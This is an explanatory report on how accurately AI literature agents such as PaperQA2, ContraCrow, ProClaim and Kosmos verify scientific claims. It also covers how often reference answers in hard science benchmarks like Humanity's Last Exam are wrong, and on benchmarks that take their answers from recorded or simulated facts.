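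Papers mostly cite work that agrees with them, so an expert wrote negated versions of some SciFact claims to obtain contradictions. No claim in SciFact has both a supporting and a contradicting abstract. But when Wadden and colleagues tried their software on claims about COVID-19, it found one abstract reporting that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir reduced the amount of virus and another reporting that the treatment had failed. The researchers did not try to decide whether a claim was true overall, because that would take a systematic review by a team of experts. *SciFact-Open* (2022) kept the same three verdicts and moved the task towards searching the wider literature.

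PaperQA2, an agent from the non-profit FutureHouse, searches the literature at large and can revise its search after seeing the results. It looks up candidate papers, follows their citations to others, and ranks passages. A language model then summarises each passage and scores its relevance to the question (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024, *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*). The best summaries go into the final answer.

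Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for biologists who held or were studying for a PhD. But it declined to answer about a fifth of the questions, so it got 66.0% of all the questions right, about the same as the biologists' 67.7%.

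ContraCrow, a system built on PaperQA2, extracts the claims from a paper and searches the literature for anything that contradicts them. In 93 biology papers, it found an average of 35 claims per paper and flagged an average of 2.3 as contradicted. Experts who read its evidence and reasoning agreed with 70% of the flags they examined. Other experts judged a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims from the same passages without seeing ContraCrow's reasoning. They agreed with ContraCrow on 60% of the claims and with each other on 75.5%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect ContraCrow was overconfident.

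Even a correct flag doesn't mean that the original paper was wrong. ContraCrow flagged a 1985 claim that a protein occurs only in the fluid interior of human fibroblasts, which are connective-tissue cells. Later work also found the protein in other parts of cells. FutureHouse has since used literature-search agents to audit the reference answers of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

### How accurate are current systems?

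In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several systems on 718 claims from expert-maintained databases. One claim is that the protein CSK directly activates the protein SRC. The reference answer is "refute", because CSK switches SRC off. Systems could also answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss.

On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the reference answer 60.3% of the time when it was given one abstract chosen by experts, and 52.2% of the time when it was given the top five abstracts from a search engine. In both cases it answered "refute" too often because it treated a lack of support as a contradiction.

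Ai and colleagues' system, ProClaim, breaks a claim into smaller ones and searches for papers in rounds. A small language model extracts relevant facts from each paper and labels them as supporting, refuting or neutral. ProClaim stores these facts outside the main model's prompt, and a separate program estimates after each round whether there is enough evidence. If the search stops too early, the evidence may be one-sided, but more searching can bring in irrelevant papers.

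The table shows agreement with the reference answers on the three biology sets. The last column combines them in proportion to their size.

| System | Protein signalling (101 claims) | Signal molecules and their receptors (305) | Gene regulation (125) | All 531 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 63% | 53% | 21% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, five abstracts | 66% | 48% | 60% | 54% |
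| OpenScholar | 36% | 50% | 22% | 41% |
| PaperQA2 | 71% | 70% | 79% | 72% |
| Claude Code | 83% | 74% | 82% | 78% |
| Codex | 86% | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| ProClaim | 80% | 78% | 72% | 77% |

ProClaim agreed with the reference answer on 73% of the 718 claims, compared with 68% for the general-purpose coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The advantage comes entirely from claims about nuclear physics and planets. In biology, the three systems perform about equally, so a specialised checker has no clear advantage there over a general agent with the same search tools.

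The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off, so newer models would probably do better. OpenScholar scored low mostly because it answered "uncertain" on more than half of the signalling claims and nearly three quarters of the gene-regulation claims. Claude scored 21% without a search partly because Ai and colleagues removed gene-regulation claims that a model could answer from memory.

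In a sample of 200 claims, the same model agreed with the reference answer 77% of the time when it read the extracted facts, 70% when it read the full papers and 65% when it read only the abstracts.

### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos is a research agent from the company Edison Scientific. It takes a dataset and a goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked independent scientists to check them. The percentages they published correspond to these counts:

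| Type of statement | Statements | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. A typical report has three or four findings with about 25 claims each, so at the overall rate it would include roughly 15 to 20 inaccurate claims.

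The scientists repeated the data analyses in their own code, and one of them found that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some mice, which made a weak correlation look strong. They checked the literature statements by searching for evidence themselves, without seeing the papers Kosmos had cited. The 82.1% therefore measures how often the statements were right, not how often the citations supported them.

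The scientists judged synthesis statements only on whether the conclusion followed from the results in the report, which they were told to assume were correct. In one case, a type of membrane fat made up 31.0% of the total in cooled mice and 30.0% in warm ones. Kosmos concluded that the mice were remodelling their membranes to adapt to the cold. The evaluator rejected this conclusion because the difference was small and the value for the control mice fell between the other two.

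One literature statement that failed was about carnosine, a small molecule found in muscle and brain. Kosmos wrote that carnosine has specialised roles at the cell membrane, where it binds metal ions and neutralises reactive molecules other than aldehydes. The evaluator agreed that it binds metals. However, carnosine dissolves in water, which makes a special role at the membrane less likely, and the evidence mainly shows that it neutralises aldehydes. This counts as one error if the statement is checked whole, but as one supported claim and two unsupported ones if it is split up. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to compare between audits that split statements differently.

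The audit also had no final category for untested claims. The instructions for literature statements defined "refuted" as not supported by the literature, which covers both untested claims and claims that studies contradict. Evaluators could answer "unsure", but if the problem was a statement's wording, Mitchener and colleagues clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

### Does the citation support the claim?

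A citation can fail because the paper doesn't exist, is about something else, or is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, checked 4,863 citations from three models that anyone can download (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4). The models gave these citations while using search tools to answer open questions in biomedicine.

Only about 35 of the citations, or 0.7%, were fabricated. GLM-5.1 did much worse than the other two models: 15% of its identifiers matched no record, and most of those were clinical trial registration numbers. An early version of Jeong's check overstated the problem more than tenfold because it counted temporary database failures as missing papers.

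For the citations that existed, a judge model read each paper's title and abstract. It rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. A second judge model rated 10.6% as not supporting the claim. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

Jeong gives no separate rate for irrelevant papers, but it should be no higher than the 10.6% to 15.9% of citations that gave no support, since an irrelevant paper can't support a claim. The many citations that only partly supported their claims matter more to a careful reader. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends checking that a source supports the precise claim, and fewer than four in ten of all the citations meet that standard.

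These figures don't cover the strongest commercial models, and human writers also cite sources that don't support their claims. Skarlinski and colleagues had experts grade statements from Wikipedia articles about human genes and from articles on the same genes written with help from PaperQA2. The cited source did not support 24.9% of the Wikipedia statements and 13.5% of the AI-generated ones.

### What the literature cannot settle

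Studies may disagree because they tested slightly different questions. Metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, works better for some patients than for others. In 2011, researchers reported that patients with a variant near a gene called *ATM* were more likely to reach their blood-sugar target on metformin. A year later, the Diabetes Prevention Program, a study of people at high risk of diabetes, found no evidence that the variant affected how well metformin delayed the disease.

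van Leeuwen, Nijpels and colleagues (2012), in *A gene variant near ATM is significantly associated with metformin treatment response*, then pooled five groups totalling 4,443 patients, two of them from the 2011 study. Each copy of the variant multiplied the odds of reaching the target by 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.13 to 1.38. In the group where researchers had first discovered the effect, the figure was 1.64. If half the patients without the variant reach the target, 1.64 implies that about 62% of those with one copy do, and 1.25 implies about 56%. Van Leeuwen and colleagues left the discovery group out of the pooled analysis because first reports tend to overstate an effect.

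They also left out the Diabetes Prevention Program because it measured whether diabetes was delayed, while the original claim was about controlling it. The program's result was also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. A system that retrieved only this study might wrongly answer "refuted" to the claim that the variant predicts metformin response. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) presents the case as an example of small differences in study design leading to different conclusions.

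The verdict may also change over time. According to *The C Allele of ATM rs11212617 Associates With Higher Pathological Complete Remission*, a later study of 13,123 people failed to replicate the association. A checker would have had good reason to support the claim in 2012 but would have much less today.

Software that reads only abstracts can also pick up a wrong confidence interval from the pooled analysis. The abstract gives the interval as 1.33 to 1.38, which can't be right because it has to contain the estimate of 1.25. The correct interval is in the body of the paper.

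In 2010, researchers reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, even in its DNA. Two other groups published evidence against this in 2012, but the journal did not retract the paper until 2025. A checker that retrieved only the original abstract would find clear support for the claim. Searching a database of retractions would now reveal that the paper was retracted, but it would not identify other papers that cite the finding as fact.

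A literature search can't find unpublished results. Suppose 20 laboratories test a drug that does nothing, each with a one-in-20 chance of a false positive. On average, one will find an effect. If only that laboratory publishes, the only paper on the question will support the claim that the drug works. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds that a paper may exist but be inaccessible, badly indexed or written in unexpected terms, so a failed search doesn't prove that there is no evidence.

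The correct verdict on a claim that nobody has tested is "silent." ContraCrow gave this verdict for 98% of 42 invented claims that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had studied. ProClaim's results show that a model with a few loosely related abstracts is much more likely to report a contradiction when the literature is silent.

### One model checking another

Using one language model to check another is partly circular, because models learn from much of the same text and the checker may have learned the same mistakes. Jeong's two judge models agreed with each other more closely than either did with a human reviewer. This could be because the models share errors, or because the reviewer, who was not an expert, was wrong.

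Jeong also had a model write reference answers to the research questions. Nearly all the papers the answers cited were real, but a judge model found that about 74% of the citations didn't support the claims they were cited for. If a benchmark treated those citations as correct, it would reward other models for repeating them. Jeong therefore used the answers only as background for writing rubrics.

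The main reply to the circularity objection is that retrieval ties the verdict to a document a person can read. SciFact requires each verdict to come with the sentences that justify it, and the judge model in *Tracing the Cascade* has to quote the evidence it used. A reader can then check the quotation without trusting either model. Retrieval also gives the checker information it didn't have. On the claims about signal molecules and receptors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the reference answer 53% of the time from memory and 78% of the time as part of ProClaim.

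A reader can confirm in minutes that a quoted sentence supports a claim, but a contradicting study that the search never found won't appear in the record. An average Kosmos run reads about 1,500 papers. At 15 minutes each, a person would need 375 hours to read them, and would still not know what the search had left out.

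## How often is the reference answer itself wrong?

Most published scores for AI models depend on reference answers rather than a literature search. Several recent audits suggest that the reference answers in the hardest chemistry and biology benchmarks are often wrong.

### Who writes the reference answers

Some benchmarks compute their reference answers with software, as MolecularIQ does, or take them from experimental data. For most expert-level questions, one specialist writes the question, the reference answer and an explanation of why the answer is right. Reviewers then read the submission, and the developers drop questions that current models can answer.

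Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from over a hundred subjects, went through all these stages. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI organised it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), their article in *Nature*, reports that nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed. Contributors whose questions were accepted could become co-authors, and the best questions won prizes of $500 or $5,000. About 7% of the questions are in chemistry and 11% in biology and medicine.

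A question writer may misremember a value, mistype a formula or leave out a condition that the answer depends on. The reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* had graduate degrees in the relevant fields, but they did not have to verify a rationale if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). In that time a reviewer can notice a vague question but can rarely repeat a derivation or find a specialist paper.

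Errors can also spread when developers reuse old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into later benchmarks whose developers assumed the original answers were correct. Some of these mistakes appear in many generated variants.

### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong answers

A question with a wrong reference answer looks difficult, because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. A developer who keeps only the questions that models fail will therefore keep nearly all the faulty ones.

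Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 (5%) have a wrong reference answer, and the benchmark keeps only the questions that models fail. Models fail 10% of the 950 sound questions, so 95 of those are kept. They are marked wrong on 98% of the faulty ones, since they only occasionally make the same mistake as the author, so 49 of those are kept. The benchmark then has 144 questions, of which 49 (34%) are faulty.

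In general, if a share p of submissions is faulty, and the filter keeps a share s of the sound questions and a share f of the faulty ones, the faulty share of the benchmark is pf / (pf + (1 − p)s). The result depends heavily on how good the models are:

| Sound questions that models fail | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 49 | 21% |
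| 10% | 95 | 49 | 34% |
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 72% |

As models improve, faulty submissions make up a larger share of what passes the filter, even though the authors are no more careless. More careful authors help, but not enough. If only 1% of submissions were faulty, the faulty share after the filter in the middle row would still be about 9%.

Humanity's Last Exam filtered out short-answer questions that any model the organisers tried, including GPT-4o and o1, answered correctly, and multiple-choice questions that more than one model answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and 98% of those got through, about 26% of the 13,000 questions would have wrong reference answers. This estimate is rough because contributors could try several versions of one question, and human review later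 cut the number to 2,500.

The organisers also looked for questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Like the previous filter, this one tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers, because a model with a search engine will rarely find a wrong answer that nobody else has published.

### A blind audit of the hardest questions

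An audit by several laboratories supports this argument. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) collected questions from 22 bioengineering research groups, including 380 multiple-choice questions, and unlike Humanity's Last Exam, it did not select them for difficulty. Ye and colleagues ran 21 models on the questions, then mixed the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly with 20 that every model answered correctly. Experts from 17 groups reviewed these 40 questions without knowing which set each came from and cast 231 votes.

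| | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hardest questions | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 easiest questions | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Sixteen of the hardest questions needed a change, compared with five of the easiest. A difference this large would occur by chance about once in 800 times. Reviewers often blamed ambiguous wording, superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about what "most effectively enhances" a nanoparticle's uptake may be its size for one type of cell and its charge for another.

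The reviewers recommended removing only two of the hardest questions, so the result does not show that 80% of them had a wrong answer. Some experts may have voted to revise questions because they could not solve them. But a developer who kept only the 20 hardest questions would have had a benchmark in which most questions needed work.

Ye and colleagues withheld the 21 questions and recalculated the scores on the other 359. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 90%. If it had missed all 16 hard questions they withheld, its score on the full set would have been about 86%. Nobody audited the 340 questions of intermediate difficulty. If a quarter of them need a change, as a quarter of the easiest questions did, about 85 imperfect questions remain.

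### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which found that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the reference answers conflicted with published research. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the audit covered 321 questions that need no image. Papers contradicted roughly 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation.

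FutureHouse used outside experts and its own literature agent, Crow, which is based on PaperQA2, so the audit also advertised Crow. Crow makes mistakes. In an earlier test of the related system ContraCrow, experts agreed with 70% of the contradictions it reported. If Crow's contradictions had held up at the same rate, the audit's 29% figure would fall to about 20%, although the outside experts may already have removed many false alarms. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

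The exam's organisers published lower figures. Before the release, they asked students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. The question writers and organisers discussed the students' objections. The organisers then removed or revised questions with similar faults and repeated the exercise on another 200, which led to an estimate of 15.4% for the whole exam. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 20%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count as disagreement.

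| Figure | Questions | Judges | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | Chemistry and biology, text only | FutureHouse's agent and outside experts | Published research contradicts the reference answer |
| 25% | Biology, chemistry and health | Several expert reviewers | At least one reviewer disagrees with the reference answer |
| 18% | Biology, chemistry and health | Several expert reviewers | Experts still disagree after several reviews |
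| 15.4% | All subjects | Students who solved the questions | Auditors disagree with the reference answer |

The choice between one dissenter and several matters because experts make mistakes too. If three reviewers work independently and each wrongly objects to 10% of sound questions, about 27% of sound questions will receive at least one objection. The organisers consider the single-dissenter method close to FutureHouse's, and their 25% is close to FutureHouse's 29%. They also write that in several cases one reviewer knew of an essential source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

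Requiring agreement has the opposite weakness. Authors who defend their own answers may persuade a student who knows less about the subject, so some wrong answers probably remained after the discussion.

The organisers give two other reasons for doubting outside audits. Some questions come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search cannot confirm. Some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, while an auditor may look for a source that proves an answer. Both points are reasonable, but if only the contributor has seen the evidence, nobody else can find the contributor's mistakes.

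None of the four figures directly measures how many reference answers are wrong, because published research and panels can both be mistaken. For chemistry and biology, the organisers' own figure of 18% is a cautious estimate, and even at that rate nearly one question in five is unsafe to grade against.

### HLE-Verified

For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the reference answer and the rationale separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the outside experts' judgments and the models' attempts. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently repaired the faulty questions without changing what the questions tested, and in-house experts chose the final version.

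Of the 2,500 questions, 668 were accepted unchanged, 1,143 were repaired and 689 were left as uncertain. Many repairs may have changed only the rationale, which most graders ignore, so the 46% repair rate does not mean that 46% of the reference answers were wrong.

Zhai and colleagues also analysed the questions that had not passed the first stage. In biology and medicine, they judged 38.2% of the reference answers to these questions to be wrong. If biology and medicine questions failed the first stage as often as the others did, these wrong answers would make up about 28% of all the biology and medicine answers, close to FutureHouse's figure. More than 92% of the questions themselves were valid. In chemistry, 67.3% of the reference answers and 73.3% of the questions were valid.

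Of the biology answers that needed repair, 97% were incorrect, compared with about 70% in chemistry. One biology reference answer attributed complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements to damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem. The correct location is the midbrain, where that nerve originates. More than half of the faults in the chemistry questions were notation errors that changed the meaning. In chemical notation, a missing plus sign can turn a common ion into a molecule that cannot exist.

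One chemistry question involved a complex of three copies of a protein and three lipid molecules. The original question gave wrong molecular masses, so no solution satisfied the equation. In the repaired version, the total is 101,553 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of one hydrogen atom):

3 × protein + 3 × lipid = 101,553

A lipid mass of 1,501 daltons fits cardiolipin, a lipid found in bacterial and mitochondrial membranes, and leaves 32,350 daltons for each protein. An error of 100 daltons in the protein's mass would shift the lipid's mass by the same amount and point to a different molecule. Checking whether the masses added up exposed a fault in the benchmark.

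Zhai and colleagues then compared models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns below cover only the items whose question or reference answer they had changed. Newer models have since overtaken all the models shown.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
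| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

In the table, GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions but only 10 on the whole set, so the repaired questions must make up about 26% of the set. The gains for four of the other models imply the same figure. About a quarter of the exam's text-only questions therefore had a fault that could change a score, well above the organisers' estimate of 15.4%.

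### Did the models influence the repairs?

One objection is that models helped decide which questions were faulty. Experts could re-examine a question because every strong model had failed it. Models also proposed and compared repairs, then checked the results. If an expert changed a correct reference answer because of a model's mistake, scores would rise because the reference answer had moved closer to the models' answers.

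The selection of questions could also be biased. References that the models disagree with attract attention whether they are right or wrong, but wrong references that the models agree with attract less. Those stay in the benchmark, and the models get points they don't deserve.

Zhai and colleagues reply that the models' answers were only supporting evidence and that experts made the final decisions. They did not treat agreement among models as proof of correctness, and they left more than a quarter of the questions unresolved rather than force a verdict. The published examples are easy to check without a model, although Zhai and colleagues chose them. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained about as much from the corrections as its competitors did.

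From the table, GPT-5.2 must have scored about 40% on the unchanged questions, compared with 52% on the repaired ones. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the figures are about 24% and 43%. The selection effect predicts that the repaired questions would be easier for the models, because a sound question got into the exam only if it was hard, whereas a faulty one did not have to be. But the same gap would also appear if the repairs were biased towards the models' answers, or if some of the uncertain questions had wrong references, which would lower the scores on the unchanged set.

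Experts could separate these explanations by comparing the original and repaired answers without knowing which was which and without seeing any model's output. Testing models that had played no part in the repairs would also help. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists took a related precaution by judging the question and its reference answer before judging the model's reply. In BioEVAL, the models' scores determined which questions the experts reviewed, but the experts voted without knowing those scores.

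### Reference answers that go out of date

A reference answer can become outdated within a few years. For example, older biology textbooks give 36 to 38 as the number of ATP molecules a cell can make from one molecule of glucose, while newer ones give about 30 to 32.

Breaking down a glucose molecule produces four ATP directly. It also loads electrons onto carrier molecules, ten of NADH and two of FADH₂, which deliver them to a membrane in the mitochondria. The energy of the electrons pumps protons across the membrane, and the protons drive an enzyme that makes ATP as they flow back. Biochemists once credited each NADH with three ATP and each FADH₂ with two:

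4 + (10 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 38

Two of the NADH form outside the mitochondria, and in some tissues their electrons yield one ATP fewer each, which gives 36. Later measurements indicated that an NADH pumps about ten protons and an FADH₂ about six, and that each ATP costs about four. This gives 2.5 ATP per NADH and 1.5 per FADH₂:

4 + (10 × 2.5) + (2 × 1.5) = 32

With the same deduction for electrons from outside the mitochondria, the total is 30.

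If a benchmark's reference answer is 38, from an old textbook, and the newer value is 32, a grading program with a 10% tolerance will accept anything from 34.2 to 41.8 and mark the newer value wrong. On a benchmark with many outdated references, newer knowledge would lower a model's score.

The reviewing rules for Humanity's Last Exam recommend adding a date, such as "as of 2024", to questions about law, since a court or parliament can change the correct answer. A date is less useful for the ATP question, because cells were making the same amount of ATP when textbooks gave the figure as 38.

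Findings that are still in dispute, such as the link between the *ATM* variant and the response to metformin, will become outdated sooner. HLE-Verified has a category for questions that later results have invalidated, but this was not the most common fault in any subject. The exam was only about a year old, so this is weak evidence of how well its answers will last.

The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, to correct errors and add questions. Developers will then have to state which version they used, because corrections to the questions and reference answers can raise a model's score by ten points, as they did for GPT-5.2.

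### What wrong references do to scores

If 18% of the reference answers are wrong, a chemist or biologist who answered every question correctly would score about 82%, apart from a few chance matches. At FutureHouse's figure of 29%, the ceiling would be 71%. The questions and answers of Humanity's Last Exam are public, so a model may have seen them in training. A score well above the ceiling would suggest that the model had learned the faulty answers, and the organisers keep a private set of questions to detect such overfitting.

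Wrong references also narrow the gaps between models. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, and two models answer 60% and 50% of the other questions correctly. If neither model ever matches a wrong reference, they score 48% and 40%, so a gap of ten points becomes eight. If the weaker model learned from the same outdated sources the benchmark used and matches half of the wrong references, it scores 50% and overtakes the stronger one.

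The corrections did not change the ranking of the seven models on HLE-Verified as a whole, but GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first on the repaired questions alone. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that correcting the labels in two older image-recognition tests also left the ranking of the models unchanged, but that larger models reproduced the systematic label errors more often than smaller ones. With enough mislabelled data, the smaller models could therefore be more useful in practice.

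Wrong reference answers also distort measured calibration. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time will score only 72% on a benchmark where 20% of the references are wrong, so it will look overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the repaired questions fell from 63 to 28, where 0 is perfect. Much of that drop follows directly from the higher accuracy, so it is not separate evidence that the repairs were right.

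Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence rose by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model, after the wording of a faulty question was fixed. Low confidence may therefore help developers find badly worded questions, but it can't reveal a wrong reference answer to a clear question, because the model isn't given the reference. A confident answer that the grader marks wrong is a warning sign of that error, especially if several models give the same answer. An expert still has to check whether the models or the question's author made the mistake.

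## Can measurements replace expert opinion as the reference?

Benchmark developers who distrust experts' answers can instead take the reference from something that was done or measured, such as the deletion of a known gene, a simulation run with a known input, or an experiment run after the model's training ended. This is especially attractive in biology, where careful analysts often reach different conclusions from the same data. According to *BioAgent Bench* (2026), this happens most when the effects are small, for example in comparisons of gene activity between slightly different groups of cells. Some benchmarks still grade against published analyses. In *BixBench3* (2026), agents start from the raw data of 20 published studies, averaging 67 gigabytes each, and try to reproduce 138 tables and other results. An agent could lose credit for a defensible choice that the original researchers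 didn't make.

### Facts that somebody recorded

Suppose a laboratory deletes one gene from some cells, leaves other cells alone, and measures the activity of every gene in both groups. A model must then identify the missing gene from the measurements. The reference answer needs no interpretation because the laboratory knows which gene it deleted.

Anthropic built the 99 questions of BioMysteryBench on facts of this kind. Other questions ask which organ a set of cells came from, which virus infected a patient (confirmed by a separate PCR test), or which samples belong to a person's mother and father. The model can install software, download reference data and use any method, because only its final answer is graded.

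A fact recorded about an experiment may not be detectable in its data. Deleting a few letters of a gene can disable the protein while the cell keeps copying the gene into RNA at the same rate, so a table of RNA levels might show nothing unusual. Anthropic therefore required every question writer to submit a validation notebook, a file of code and results showing that the signal exists. But the writer already knows which gene to examine, while a solver has to find it among about 20,000, some of which will differ between the samples by chance.

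Up to five experts attempted each question. At least one expert solved 76 of them, and none solved the other 23. Anthropic had already removed four more unsolved questions because they were malformed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the 76 solved questions and 23.5% on the 23 unsolved ones. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 30% on the unsolved questions. Anthropic concluded that its latest models outperform panels of five experts on some hard questions.

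That comparison favours the models because the set contains only questions the experts failed, so the experts score zero on it by definition. The experts would have looked better if Anthropic had instead collected the questions that Claude missed in all five attempts. Any mistaken records would also end up among the 23 questions, just as wrong reference answers accumulated in Humanity's Last Exam.

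Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview analyse how consistently the earlier models succeeded. Of the expert-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once in five attempts, it solved 86% at least four times. Of the questions it solved at least once but experts could not solve, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice.

Those percentages are consistent with the 23.5% average only if Opus 4.6 solved nine of the 23 questions at least once: four reliably, one three times, and four once or twice. With so few questions, the true reliable share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar drop, from 75% to 22%, so the pattern is probably real. A user who gets a correct-looking answer to a very hard question may not get it again on a second try.

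Anthropic wrote the benchmark and tested its own models on it. CompBioBench, a set of 100 tasks, comes from the drug companies Genentech and Roche rather than an AI laboratory. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* describes how CompBioBench's developers create a single right answer by removing or scrambling the labels of real datasets, or by adding synthetic data. For example, a developer could swap the labels of one man's and one woman's tissue samples and ask a model to find the swap, which activity in genes on the Y chromosome would reveal. The method relies on the other labels being right, since an old, unnoticed mix-up in the same dataset would give the question a second correct answer.

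OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 83% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82%. Claude Code scored 81% with Opus 4.6 and 78% with Opus 4.7. On 100 tasks, differences of a few points mean little. The systems differed more on the hardest questions, where Opus 4.6 scored 69%, GPT-5.4 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49%.

### Answers planted in simulated data

Real data limit a developer to what somebody happened to record. A developer can avoid this limit by writing a simulation, a program that generates patients, genes and laboratory errors according to chosen rules, so the right analysis and its result are known in advance.

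Li and Ho (2026) did this in GeneBench, a set of 103 problems in genetics and related fields. In June 2026, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) dropped three of the problems, redesigned 54 and added 29, for a total of 129. Each problem gives a model messy data files and a short prompt that defines the quantity to estimate but not how to estimate it. The model has to make 3 to 13 decisions that change the result, with a median of six.

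Analyses that involve a long chain of decisions are hard to grade with real data. Suppose an analysis has six decisions, and at each one a model has a 10% chance of making a reasonable choice that the question writer didn't consider. Only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of sound analyses would then reach the reference answer. With 13 decisions, the share falls to 25%, so even a perfect analyst would score poorly on the benchmark.

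Li and Ho use two kinds of test to prevent this. They try other reasonable choices, such as a different cutoff for discarding poor-quality samples, and check that the answer stays within the accepted range. They also run ablations, which repeat the analysis with one necessary step missing or done wrongly, and check that the answer falls clearly outside the range. If both checks hold, only an analysis that gets every important decision right will pass.

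One problem concerns an invented screening programme for the gene DRX1. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy. The model has to estimate the chance that a person with a negative test is still a carrier, and then a couple's risk of having an affected child. The test detects one kind of fault less well in people of African ancestry, so a model that uses a single detection rate for everybody will get the wrong answer.

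A hypothetical example shows how far off a model's answer can be when it assumes the wrong detection rate. If 100 of 1,000 people are carriers and the test finds 70 of them, then 30 of the 930 people who test negative are carriers, or 3.2%. A model that assumes the test finds 90 carriers would calculate 10 out of 910, or 1.1%. An ablation confirms that a gap like this is wider than the accepted range.

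In the actual problem, the accepted chance of being a carrier after a negative test is 0.0396, and the risk for the couple is 0.00277. The couple's risk is that 0.0396 multiplied by the partner's chance of being a carrier and by ¼, the chance that a child of two carriers inherits both faulty copies, so the partner's chance must be about 0.28. A model that calculates the partner's chance only from the partners who took a test will get a different number, because they are not typical of the whole list.

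Even in a simulated problem, the correct answer may differ from the value used to generate the data. If a program simulates 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it may produce 57 heads. An analyst who sees only the tosses should answer 0.57, and it would be unfair to mark that wrong because the program used 0.60. Li and Ho grade against the value that the correct analysis recovers from the data.

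Outside experts still found mistakes in the planted answers. Eleven reviewers examined 84 problems, and Li and Ho withdrew two because of fatal faults. In one problem that remained, the program behind the reference answer was meant to apply a standard method for measuring how far two traits share genetic causes, but implemented it wrongly. In another, a faulty formula made simulated children resemble their parents too little. Li and Ho repaired both. No outside expert reviewed the other 47 problems, so some may contain similar errors.

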